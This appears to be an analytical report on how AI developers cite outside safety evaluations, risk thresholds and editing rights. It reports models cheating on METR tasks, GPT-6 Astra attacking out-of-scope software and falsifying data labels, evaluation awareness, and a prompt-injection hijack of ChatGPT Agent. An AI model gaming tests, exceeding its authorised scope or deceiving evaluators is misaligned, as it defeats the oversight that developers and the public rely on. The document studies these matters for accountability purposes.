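| Hacking, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | An attempt to break into one hardened browser |
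| AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | 41 real faults from research experiments |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | METR's time horizon on software tasks |

A model could answer virology questions better than most virologists and still fail to get a novice through months of laboratory work.

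OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance, but it also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A model can therefore exceed an indicative score without crossing the threshold. A model that scores lower may still be unsafe, because OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a capability as a lower bound on what users might later achieve.

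Letting a company use its own judgement is useful when a test is faulty. An early version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, overstated what models could do, and a company bound by the scores might have misclassified its models. But the same freedom lets a company discount a sound test because the result is inconvenient.

The threshold definitions also leave room for disagreement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and warns that models might help human hackers enormously before they automate attacks. If an evaluator measured such help, OpenAI could argue that the model was below High because it had automated nothing. It could also argue that the model had reached High, because the threshold is the removal of bottlenecks to hacking, "including by" automation, which suggests that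 automation is only one way to meet it.

### METR's request for clear criteria

In 2025, METR tried to find out how OpenAI would decide whether gpt-oss had reached the High threshold. The scope rules kept METR from judging the release itself, but one of its six urgent requests was that OpenAI state clear criteria and explain why it chose them and why it used ProtocolQA. For example, METR wanted to know which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI's o3 was close to High and had fallen short of the experts only on ProtocolQA, which raised the question of whether a model that also succeeded on ProtocolQA would count as High.

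OpenAI said ProtocolQA measured an ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. On the criteria, it said it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

The mention of safeguards is odd because, under the framework, OpenAI first assesses how capable a model is and then whether the safeguards are good enough. If safeguards also influence the capability assessment, a company could rate a well-protected model as less capable than it is. OpenAI may only have been describing the whole process loosely.

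METR raised the matter again after reading OpenAI's published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. METR classified its request as partially addressed and wrote that it hoped OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny.

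OpenAI's two answers are compatible, since a company can set threshold scores in advance and then weigh them with other evidence. But outsiders could not see the thresholds, so they could not check whether gpt-oss had stayed below them or whether OpenAI had set them before it knew the results. Even if OpenAI had answered fully, METR would have had no say in where the thresholds should be, because OpenAI had asked it only whether the justifications were clear, not whether they were valid.

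OpenAI has since disclosed more in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives both OpenAI's indicative score for the virology questions and the model's result. Readers can compare the two, but publishing them together doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the threshold before it had the result.

### METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave the lowest estimate, and even that had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different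 rate.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold in hours, so even a precise estimate would not have determined the model's classification. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and therefore did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This reasoning assumes that the state of the art is well short of Critical. That was sensible in June 2026, but the assumption will become less useful as models improve. If every new model is only slightly better than the last, one of them could reach Critical without being significantly ahead of its competitors. The comparison is also little help in judging whether a model reaches High, since the best existing models might already be close to that threshold. OpenAI's decision to place GPT-5.6 Sol below High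 therefore rested on its own evidence.

### Where outside findings and classifications differ

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra more cautiously than an outside result suggested. In Irregular's tests, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, which on its own would point to a level below Critical, but OpenAI gave more weight to its own, more alarming results.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It based this on several days of internal tests and on "expert assessments", which could have come from staff or outsiders. On 3 September, it confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

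Developers do not always resolve doubts in their own favour. As a precaution, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads related to Astra and hacking on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also planned to limit the model's most advanced hacking capabilities to a group of testers at first.

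OpenAI applied a demanding standard of proof here by acting once it could no longer rule out the higher level. But for AI self-improvement, it placed Astra below High partly because the model had not reached an indicative score. The framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be in either direction, and the standard it chooses can decide the outcome. For example, when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the confidence interval extended to 11,400 hours, which makes the estimate too uncertain to rule out much.

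Some outside findings concern behaviour for which the developer has set no threshold. UK AISI found that in a simulation Astra sometimes attacked software unrelated to its task, but OpenAI's High and Critical levels apply to capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI treats a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a "research category" without levels. Such a finding can still matter, because if a model is High or Critical in another area, OpenAI requires its case for the safeguards to hold up against this behaviour. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 was also about a tendency, in that case to deceive.

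No evaluator seems to have publicly declared that a released model crossed a threshold while its developer denied it. This is only weak evidence that evaluators and developers agree, because developers rarely ask evaluators to classify a model, and METR would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish a classification based on non-public information.

Outside evidence has had a clearer effect on how developers test their models and what they claim about them. METR's advice made OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss more demanding, which increased the chance of a High result. METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct what it had said about training pressure on Claude's chain of thought. There is no public evidence that the developer changed its overall verdict on the model in either case.

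### Should the developer have the last word?

Deciding whether a finding crosses a threshold requires combining evidence, and the developer has more of it than anyone else. An evaluator usually studies one or two domains, while the developer also sees internal incidents, unpublished test results and the details of its safeguards. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's benchmark scores to reach its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer is also responsible for the consequences of a release, whereas an evaluator with a veto could block a harmless product without losing much itself.

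These are good reasons for the developer to make the release decision. They are weaker reasons for it to be the only judge of whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it can lose a great deal if the model has. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. According to Williams and Freund, it replaced its earlier policy partly because reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. Anthropic responded by weakening the link between thresholds and these consequences. This reduces the incentive to understate a model's capabilities, but it also makes the thresholds less protective.

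A developer could instead keep the release decision and ask each evaluator to state in writing whether the model has crossed the thresholds in the evaluator's domain. If the developer disagreed, it would have to explain why. METR's opinion that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold is close to such a statement, though METR gave no opinion on the High threshold.

### When the criteria move

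Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that threshold and kept a more demanding one, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model that could replace junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress would therefore no longer cross a threshold. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to respond to a model at the lower threshold by making an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

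Williams and Freund do not suggest that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit a particular model. But outsiders have difficulty telling whether a change is a useful correction or just convenient for the company, especially if the company does not explain it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, so they recommend change logs. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes one.

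OpenAI had defined its risk thresholds more clearly than it had decided what to do when a model reached one. In April 2025, it committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update its framework before it had such a model. It described safeguards in detail only for the High level. On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

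OpenAI had a fair reason to revise a document that, according to The Free Press Journal, largely dates to 2023, and it said it was making its safeguards tougher. But the 2025 framework contains no detailed Critical standard that readers could use to check Astra's protections. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

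### Would fixing the thresholds in advance help?

Ideally, METR would like developers to publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model, but it recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's "internal pre-registered thresholds" for gpt-oss did not meet even this weaker condition.

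Pre-registration has to cover the scoring rules as well as the threshold. Suppose OpenAI had announced in advance that a time horizon of 50 hours would count as Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours would have been below that threshold, but it would have been above it if METR had discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes. METR had a standard rule for scoring cheating before it tested the model, but still did not trust the result. A developer therefore needs some freedom to depart from its plan when a test fails in an unexpected way, but outsiders should be able to see when it does.

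A published threshold is also of little use if only the developer can measure it. Around the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' progress on perplexity, although it considers the figures competitively sensitive.

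The Greek news site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI proposed using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each result.

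METR's compromise would be easier to adopt. A developer that did not want to publish its thresholds could give them to an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement before testing began. The evaluator could then report whether the developer had kept to them, provided the agreement allowed it to publish a finding that the developer had not.

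## How do developers cite external testing in system cards and public statements?

Most people who hear about an evaluator's findings hear about them from the developer, in a system card, a launch announcement or a reply to the press. Any summary leaves things out, so what matters is whether readers can still judge how much the outside work proves. For that, a citation has to tell them:

- who tested the model
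- when they tested it, and for how long
- which version they tested, and whether its safeguards were on
- which limits the evaluator put on its own results
- whether the developer could edit or block the evaluator's report
- where to find the full report.

Developers have little reason to leave out the evaluator's name, since a respected evaluator makes the testing look thorough. The other items often make the same testing look less impressive. For example, a finding that a model rarely deceives people is less convincing once readers know that the evaluator had three days to test it.

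### METR on GPT-5

In its November 2025 post about external testing, OpenAI named METR as one of the groups whose GPT-5 work it had reviewed before publication and linked to METR's report. OpenAI also disclosed its right to approve such reports.

The post was much vaguer about METR's findings. OpenAI listed METR's time horizon among the benchmarks that supplemented its own tests, but gave no result. The same day, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR restated its narrow conclusion about GPT-5, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR also warned that extending its approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

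OpenAI's description of what evaluators learned from the model's reasoning is harder to reconcile with METR's account. OpenAI wrote that seeing the chain of thought had let assessors "identify cases of sandbagging" or scheming. METR had found many cases of cheating when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, but its review suggested that the model was not sandbagging. OpenAI may have meant another evaluator, because several had this access, but it did not say which. Readers who thought OpenAI meant METR would have wrongly concluded that METR found sandbagging.

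### UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026, including a summary of UK AISI's test of whether the model would attack software outside its assigned task. UK AISI published its own report 25 days later. The table compares OpenAI's summary with the account of that report in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

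| Point | OpenAI's card | UK AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| How often Astra did it | 60 of 499 runs | A complete attack in 29.2% of runs |
| Earlier models | No figures | 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 |
| Under stricter instructions | 2 of 500 runs | Still occasionally |
| Asking for permission | Often (81%), but Astra sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%) | Often, while the two earlier models never asked |
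| Safeguards during the test | Not mentioned | Classifiers against hacking switched off |
| Awareness of the simulation | Frequent, with an unclear effect | The main limitation |

OpenAI kept many details that a company might have preferred to omit. It reported that in a subset of runs, Astra considered the scope of the exercise every time and still often exceeded it. It also relayed a reason not to be reassured by Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

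The most important thing missing from the card is UK AISI's comparison with earlier models, in which Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI claims in the card's opening overview that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI based its claim on a wider set of tests. In one, a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

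OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it published the card. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, and the two rates for Astra probably come from different sets of runs, since 60 of 499 is only 12%. OpenAI could have added the result later, as it updated other parts of the card. On 9 September it revised the alignment section to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 29 September, the day after UK AISI's report, it added an appendix about always-on agents that run on Astra. As of 20 October, the card's change log had no entry about UK AISI's report.

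The omission about safeguards worked against OpenAI, because readers of the summary could assume that Astra had attacked its simulated targets with its standard safeguards in place. UK AISI noted that these safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but added that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary.

### Apollo and Gray Swan in the same card

OpenAI's summary of Apollo Research's work on Astra comes closer to passing the test. It states that Apollo had three days, and that on two of them it had fast access to a near-final, representative checkpoint and its visible chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

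Because OpenAI gives the number of runs, readers can calculate how likely a smaller test would have been to find falsified labels. At a rate of 0.17%, an evaluator that ran Astra only 100 times, as Apollo did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any.

OpenAI also included Apollo's judgement that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the short window and Astra's awareness of being evaluated. Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. OpenAI does not give the calendar dates or state its rights over what Apollo may publish.

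This appears only in the eighth section of a long document. In the seven-point overview at the start, OpenAI mentions external jailbreak testing and the limitations that evaluation awareness creates, but names no outside evaluator. Many people will read only the overview, so a caveat found only in the body may have little effect on what the public believes.

The way a developer reports a number can also make outside results look better or worse than its own. OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's success in resisting hidden instructions at 99.79% per attack. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. The second figure sounds far worse, but much of the difference comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

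1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.085

so *p* is about 0.6%, which means that Astra would resist about 99.4% of single attacks. Gray Swan's scenarios surely vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough conversion. OpenAI printed the number of attempts, without which nobody could make it.

### Reports that appear on release day

Readers depend less on the developer's summary if the evaluator publishes its own report at the same time. METR's list of published work, *Featured Research*, dates its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Readers could therefore immediately compare the system card's description of METR's findings with METR's own report. This seems to be a change for Anthropic, because METR's earlier evaluations of Claude models came out after release. For example, METR published its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, but Anthropic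 had released the model in February.

Neither same-day publication nor METR's "Partnership" label settles how independent a report is. The label shows only that a company was involved. METR uses it for the Opus 5.5 evaluation, for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve, and for the Frontier Risk Report, which the companies could not block. To learn who could edit what, readers have to open each report and look for METR's note on its independence.

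When an evaluator publishes nothing, the system card has to include all the necessary information, as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 largely did for Apollo's inconclusive work.

### Citing the limits of an unwelcome result

Developers also point out the limits of outside tests when the results are bad for them. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had hardened against attack without planting a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards against helping with high-risk hacking, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka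 modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

OpenAI's point is relevant because a customer who asked the released model to attack a network would have to get past those safeguards. But the safeguards affect who can use the ability, and UK AISI was testing whether the model has it. OpenAI also raised the difference between versions here, but had not specified the version in its summary of UK AISI's alignment test on Astra. Its defence would be more convincing if it stated the version every time.

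UK AISI had itself described more serious weaknesses. The network had automated protection, but no security team to notice and respond to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI considered the network unusual because it was small and had no cloud services.

News summaries can also distort a result. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the exercise in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, but Help Net Security gave a median of 15.4 hours and $168. TRT Haber's figures probably describe an unusually fast run.

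### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The same problems arise when developers cite outside benchmarks in their marketing. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. It measures general ability and does not directly relate to OpenAI's risk thresholds.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's system for managing context, the information available to a model as it works. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, a claim that only the second score supports.

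noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, argues that both figures are legitimate but describe different things, and that nobody should quote either without the configuration. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions. The other score is a better guide to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's tools. For a dangerous capability, the higher figure would be the more cautious one to report, since an attacker would also use the best tools available. OpenAI's choice of words is therefore a fair description of Astra with OpenAI's software, but a misleading one of the model's lead over competitors that ARC Prize tested with the standard harness.

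OpenAI also relied on the evaluator's authority more directly by quoting Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on its launch page. Kamradt said that Astra had beaten a baseline for human efficiency on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. In the Japanese version of the page, he seems to credit OpenAI, rather than ARC Prize, with setting that baseline and testing the earlier models, probably because "our" and "we" were mistranslated.

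### FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows that readers may also need to know who paid for a benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement.

Epoch later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. It also said that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. OpenAI's access does not show that it broke this agreement. But people who thought FrontierMath had no connection to OpenAI needed to know about the partnership and the access to interpret the score.

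A confidentiality clause that covers funding is particularly harmful because it keeps the evaluator from correcting a false impression. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also had an interest in knowing about the funding, since some might have declined to help a developer test its own product. A good benchmark citation therefore has to include who paid, who has seen the answers, and who could edit the report.

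### What a well-known name adds

METR wrote in 2024 that there had been some confusion about whether it was an auditor, and that it had not intended to claim that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Nobody had formally expected its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude to inform the decision to release the models. METR did not need to be an auditor to pursue its priority, which it said was to develop the science of evaluations so that governments, other outside groups or a company's own staff could use its methods.

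Readers familiar with financial audits may expect an auditor to obtain the records it requests, apply an established standard and withhold approval if the evidence falls short. A list of evaluators in a system card can suggest this kind of scrutiny even without the word "audit". Readers may also trust a quick test as much as a thorough one by the same evaluator, or mistake a test of one risk for a judgement on the whole model.

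OpenAI's language sometimes suggests that outside testers confirmed its conclusions. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes its work with METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Yet the two government institutes had expressly warned against reading their results on OpenAI's o1 that way.

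In the same document, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, had tested GPT-4o. These figures show a wide range of backgrounds but not how thoroughly each person tested the model, since a red teamer may spend only about ten hours on it. The red teamers began about ten weeks before the launch, so OpenAI's statement that they had access for "several months before deployment" is generous unless it was counting to the later release of some features.

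A developer can benefit from an evaluator's reputation before any testing begins. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical hacking capabilities, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test the model. The card it published in September names Irregular, a private company, as the only outside tester of Astra's hacking skills. UK AISI's December report shows that a government institute also tested those skills at some point, so OpenAI may have kept its promise in full, but readers can't confirm that from the card alone.

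### The case for summaries

Developers can reply that without their summaries the public would often learn nothing. OpenAI describes system card summaries as one way it makes outside assessments public, alongside more detailed reports that some evaluators publish. Some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and others may lack the time to write a report. If OpenAI had waited for UK AISI's own account of its test on Astra, the public would have known nothing about the simulated attacks during the model's first 25 days on the market.

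OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) is a good example of what a developer can disclose. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

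OpenAI named CAISI as the evaluator, gave the month, and explained that CAISI had early access and later attacked the released system. It also plainly described the failure of its own protections. But it published the account as an example of how such partnerships improve security, and a developer can discuss a flaw fairly comfortably once it has dealt with it. A developer has less reason to volunteer a finding that casts doubt on a model it is about to release. OpenAI promises to report outside findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant.

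Summaries are worth publishing, but their benefit does not justify leaving out the facts readers need to interpret them. Most of these facts can be stated in a few words. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have added one sentence saying that METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Disclosing editing rights may require changing a confidentiality clause, but the developer can waive a clause that protects its own information. If the evaluator's report comes out later, the developer can add a link and a dated note on any important differences from the summary. OpenAI already keeps a change log for the Astra card, where it has recorded corrections to scores on a health benchmark.

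## What can a reader infer from a report the developer could have blocked or edited?

Readers have less reason to trust an evaluator's report if the developer could have edited or blocked it. How much less depends on what the developer does with reports it dislikes. If it softens them, every favourable report is weaker evidence, because it may have been critical before editing. Favourable reports keep their value as evidence if the developer blocks the others instead, and a missing report then suggests that the findings may have been unfavourable.

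An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work. An evaluator's test detects the problem in 70% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. The evaluator writes an adverse report if it finds the problem and a favourable one otherwise.

### The value of an unedited favourable report

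Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Here it asks what share of all favourable reports concern models that do have the problem. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have it. The test finds it in 140 of them and misses it in 60. The other 800 models are sound and all get favourable reports, so there are 860 favourable reports, and 60 of them are wrong:

P(problem | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 7%

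An unedited favourable report therefore lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to 7%.

Now suppose the evaluator has only a few days and finds 30% of real problems, because it has no time for better scaffolds or repeat runs. It misses 140 of the 200:

P(problem | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15%

The favourable report is just as honest as before, but it should hardly reassure anyone.

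### If the developer softens adverse reports

The better test produces 140 adverse reports. If the developer gets half of them reworded until they read as favourable, readers see 930 favourable reports: 800 on sound models, 60 on models whose problem the evaluator missed, and 70 on models whose problem the evaluator found.

P(problem | favourable) = (0.06 + 0.07) / (0.8 + 0.06 + 0.07) = 0.13 / 0.93 ≈ 14%

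Readers cannot tell the 70 softened reports from the rest, so they have to discount all 930, including those the developer never touched.

When a developer softens adverse reports, favourable reports become weaker evidence, just as they would if the test were worse. If the test finds a share *d* of problems and the developer softens a share *s* of the adverse reports, readers learn of only *d*(1 − *s*) of the problems. In this case that is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so a favourable report from a good test with heavy editing reassures readers about as much as an unedited one from a rushed test.

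The right to edit reduces a report's value even if the developer never uses it. Suppose readers think it equally likely that the developer softens half of its adverse reports or none. On average they expect it to soften a quarter, so they treat the test as if it found 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% of problems:

P(problem | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.475) / (0.2 × 0.475 + 0.8) = 0.095 / 0.895 ≈ 11%

A developer that never softens reports could bring this back down to 7% by giving up the right to do so. It could also let the evaluator state whether any edit changed the conclusions, as OpenAI has let METR do. Those statements are informative even though OpenAI has the power to approve them, because regular readers of METR's reports would notice if they disappeared.

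A developer can also soften an evaluator's findings when it has the final say over the summary, as OpenAI does in its system cards. The evaluator can correct the summary by publishing its own report, if its contract allows that.

### If the developer blocks adverse reports

Suppose instead that the developer never edits a report but blocks every adverse one, as an approval right would allow.

Favourable reports are now exactly as informative as they would be without any developer control, so a reader who sees one can still conclude that the chance of a problem is 7%. The important question is what a reader should conclude when no report appears.

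Suppose outsiders know only that there is a 50% chance a test took place, and that this chance is the same whether or not the model is sound.

| | Models | With the problem | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 500 | 100 | Silence |
| Test finds the problem | 70 | 70 | Silence |
| Test misses the problem | 30 | 30 | Favourable report |
| Model is sound and tested | 400 | 0 | Favourable report |

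Readers see no report on 570 models, of which 170 have the problem:

P(problem | silence) = (0.10 + 0.07) / (0.50 + 0.07) = 0.17 / 0.57 ≈ 30%

Silence raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 30%, which is worth noticing but easy for a developer to live with. If readers know that a test took place, the 500 untested models drop out of the calculation. The only silent cases left are those where the evaluator found something:

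P(problem | silence, test known) = 0.14 / 0.14 = 100%

The result changes quickly as readers become surer that there was a test.

| Chance that a test took place | Chance of a problem if no report appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Blocking a report does harm even if readers conclude from its absence that the evaluator found something. They still do not learn what the evaluator found, how serious it is, or whether a customer could guard against it.

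### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Vagueness gains the seller nothing, so the seller might as well reveal the number. Economists call this process unravelling.

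Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. Write *x* for everything the salesman knows, *r*(*x*) for what he reports and *θ* for the product's quality. He could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of the quality:

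E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[*θ* | *x*] for every *x*

A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average, E[*θ*]. Since one side is never below the other, the two must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore gains nothing by withholding bad data. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

In the last row of the table, readers know that a test took place, so blocking an adverse report does not improve their opinion of the model. The developer may as well publish the report and explain what it has done about the problem.

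Both results depend on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested modelling concealment by making the amount of data uncertain, but left that to others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the case in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

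The middle rows of the table show how this protects a developer. At even odds, publishing an adverse report would make readers certain of a problem, while blocking it leaves them thinking a problem is 30% likely, so the developer is better off blocking it. Even at 99%, the developer is slightly better off blocking the report, if doing so has no other downside.

Readers can draw conclusions from what a developer leaves out only if the developer normally provides specific facts that can be checked, such as who tested the model and when. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim to have done "extensive" safety testing is also too vague to check.

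### What readers gain from announcements

The example suggests that evaluators could solve this simply by announcing every engagement when it begins. The 100% row would then apply instead of the 50% row. The announcement need not include findings. Charnock and colleagues describe a minimal disclosure of this kind, in which evaluators name the developer and give the review's purpose and dates.

Announcements also help developers with nothing to hide. At even odds, a developer whose model nobody tested faces the same 30% suspicion as one that blocked a report. If evaluators published complete lists of their engagements, readers could see that there had been no test and return to 20%. The lists would have to include engagements that produced no result. Apollo Research includes at least one on its *Scheming research* page, where it reports that it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude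 Opus 4.6.

Evaluators also need to announce withdrawals. Suppose an evaluator announces a test and no report follows. If readers think it equally likely that the developer withdrew before testing began, for reasons unrelated to the model, the calculation is the same as before, and they should again put the chance of a problem at 30%. With a dated notice, they can tell when the developer withdrew. The chance stays at 20% if it withdrew before testing, but in this example a withdrawal after the evaluator has its results means that the evaluator found a problem.

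For its Frontier Risk Report, METR offered companies the option of withdrawing without public disclosure. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but because of this option they cannot tell whether another company left. METR had a practical reason for the offer, since companies might otherwise have refused to join a pilot. Charnock and colleagues also consider letting developers withdraw before findings appear. A developer could keep that right and still let the evaluator publish the date of any withdrawal.

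Announcing tests makes readers suspicious of silence, however, which gives a developer with an approval right more reason to soften an adverse report than to block it. SecureBio's current review for Anthropic, for example, needs Anthropic's approval. Readers would notice if no review ever appeared, but if a mild one did, they could not tell whether SecureBio had written something harsher. Announcements therefore work best with limits on editing. Apollo's terms with OpenAI combine the two, since Apollo announced its reports in advance and OpenAI has only a limited right to request redactions.

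A second objection is that developers may commission fewer tests if they cannot withhold the results. Herresthal (2020) examined this in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, using the example of drug companies that register their clinical trials. In her model, a biased adviser runs a series of tests for a decision-maker. If their preferences differ enough, the decision-maker does at least as well when the adviser tests in private, because an adviser who must test in public may stop sooner.

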